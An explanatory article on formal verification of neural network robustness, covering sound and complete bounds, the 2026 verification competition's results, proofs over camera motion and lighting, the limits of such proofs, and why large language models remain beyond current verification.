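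Whether a proof is sound depends on how it bounds the network's outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a sound calculation as one whose result contains every output the network can produce. If every output in that result is safe, the network is safe throughout the region. If some are unsafe, the network may still never produce them, so the tool has to split the region further or give up.

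The interval method above is sound but not complete. Suppose the margin is (x − 1/3)², so the only failure is at x = 1/3, where the margin is zero. Repeated halving never puts a box's centre exactly on 1/3, and the box that contains 1/3 never gets a positive lower bound, so the method keeps splitting forever.

A tool may return "unknown", often because its bounds were too loose, or it may time out. In both cases it has found neither a proof nor a failure, so the result is not evidence that the region is safe. The tester should give such boxes their own mark on the map. Any smaller boxes that the tool had already accepted still count as proved if the tool records them.

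Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so the 2026 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, tests whether verifiers miss planted failures that ordinary attacks struggle to find. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found failures in 45 of the benchmark's 60 problems, proved 14 safe and received one penalty. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties.

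A tool can also be unsound by design. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and an optimizer, and reports a proof if the estimated range contains no failure. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". These results have the same weakness as an L estimated from samples.

### Exhaustive search and proven failure regions

If a region contains a finite number of inputs, a program could in principle test all of them. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) starts from this idea. It considers all the images close to a given one that a person would label the same way, and a set of permitted changes, such as scratches or a different camera angle. The network is safe at the given image if none of these changes alters the label it assigns.

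Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the changes can be made in steps of one. If the steps are small enough that no other label can appear partway through one, checking both ends of every step is enough to show that the region contains no failures. Huang and colleagues call this search "exhaustive, albeit impractical". It would take far too many evaluations, as would a full grid over an image's pixels.

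Their tool instead used a logic solver to analyze the network layer by layer. It was guaranteed to find any failure in the region, but only if the steps were small enough in the sense above. For a continuous parameter such as a camera angle, a tester would need something like a valid L to know that the steps are small enough.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used similar bounds to prove that a region contains only failures. The program finds some failures with an ordinary attack and fits a box around them. It then calculates a lower bound on how far the output for the wrong label exceeds the output for every other label. If the bound is positive, every input in the box is a failure. Otherwise, the program shrinks the box and tries again. For geometric changes to images on one CIFAR-10 network, the program took about 20 minutes to produce a region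 with roughly 10^599 failing images.

Unlike the regions that XPlain excludes, a box proved in this way can't contain safe settings, so a tester can exclude it from the search without missing any.

### What the tools could settle in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a failure in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 settled.

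The 94% isn't the chance that a tool will settle a tester's own question. Almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with a tiny network, and the people who proposed the benchmarks often left out problems that were too easy. α,β-CROWN's results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved | Failure found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
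| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu problems are the most like the invented example. ACAS Xu gives turn advice based on five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The control-system problems are broader, because the property has to hold in every state the system can be in.

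The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark allowed changes to every pixel and left out the easily proved cases. The architecture matters too. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to complex operations such as the dot products in attention layers. These multiply uncertain numbers by each other, and loose bounds on the products lead to frequent false alarms.

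Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and the competition gave it full marks. This result deserves some suspicion because the benchmark's developers had removed most problems with known failures, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. No tool found a failure that contradicted ACT's answers, but ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

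More time doesn't always help. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs easier. It still timed out on 2,994 problems, including 14% of those for one network.

### Proofs over camera angle, rotation and light

A verifier needs bounds on the pixels as well as on the network to prove something about camera angle. The MetaRoom benchmark provides pixel bounds for small camera movements inside a room by recording the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over each range of movement. The verifier then checks every image within those limits. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 regions safe and finding failures in 6, on networks of 466,000 to 7.4 million weights.

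However, each proof covers only a minute movement, such as a shift of up to 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of up to 0.00025° in either direction. Covering one degree would take 2,000 such proofs, and covering one degree and 10 centimetres together would take 10 million. The limits also treat each pixel separately, so a reported failure may be an image that no camera position produces. A tester should render the scene at several settings in the range to look for a real failure.

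Changes in brightness can be much easier to verify. Adding the same amount to every pixel is a linear step, which a tool can place in front of the network with the brightness change as its only input. Moving a real lamp also changes the shadows and reflections, which need separate bounds.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calls robustness to camera motion an open problem. It derives a formula for calculating each pixel value from the camera's position and angle, then uses limits on how fast those values change to find tight linear bounds. A homography relates two views of a flat surface, so the method suits the paper's main example, a classifier for runway images. The method wouldn't directly cover a scene where one object can hide another.

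*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lets all six parameters of a robot's camera vary (three rotations and three shifts), but it draws the camera positions at random. Its guarantee is therefore statistical, like the bound from a random sample that contains no failures.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. If the images come from a renderer, the proof covers only rendered images, but a real camera adds blur, dirt and lens distortion. In the table's image-generator benchmark, a neural network replaces the camera, so a proof also covers only the images that network can produce.

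The property being proved may also be weaker than it sounds. One benchmark uses a small version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The benchmark counts the network as robust if at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems, but even when this holds, the network could still draw boxes around objects that don't exist.

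Numerical error can matter when the margin is close to zero. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted failures at inputs slightly outside the permitted limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to respect the limits exactly. They still tolerate an output error of 0.0001, but a failure that relies on this tolerance can't overturn another tool's proof.

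A tester can reduce this risk by requiring a lower bound larger than any rounding error in the deployed system, instead of just larger than zero. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, introduces larger errors, so a quantized network needs its own proof or a bound on how much its outputs can differ from the original's.

Finally, the proof applies only inside the box. A proof for rotations of up to 10° doesn't rule out failures at 11°, which an adversary is free to try.

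### Why language models remain out of reach

The competition does include a language benchmark, safeNLP, and two tools settled all 1,080 of its problems. Each problem starts with a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and many rewordings of it. A language model turns these into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks the smallest box that contains them all. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these boxes safe and found failures in the other 662.

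But the verifier checks only a small classifier with about 4,000 weights, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a failing point inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Proving that a large language model never gives a harmful answer is much harder, for several reasons:

- GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion weights, more than 250,000 times as many as the small vision transformers on which α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems unsettled.
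- A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), with no natural small box around it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens.
- The model feeds each token that it writes back into its input, so uncertainty about the start of an answer carries over into the rest.
- Nobody has a formula for "harmful". If another language model judges the answers, the proof has to cover that model too, and it still won't cover the judge's mistakes.

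Researchers are working on parts of this problem. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a step towards verifying large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a single input to a limited neighbourhood around it. A proof for such a neighbourhood would be progress, but it would cover only a tiny part of the prompts an attacker can use.

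For now, proofs are more practical for small components. One proposal from the safeNLP project is to use verified classifiers as filters that screen inputs before a larger system sees them. A tester could then prove how the classifier treats a given box of inputs, but would still have to search for prompts that get past the filter and cause the larger system to fail.
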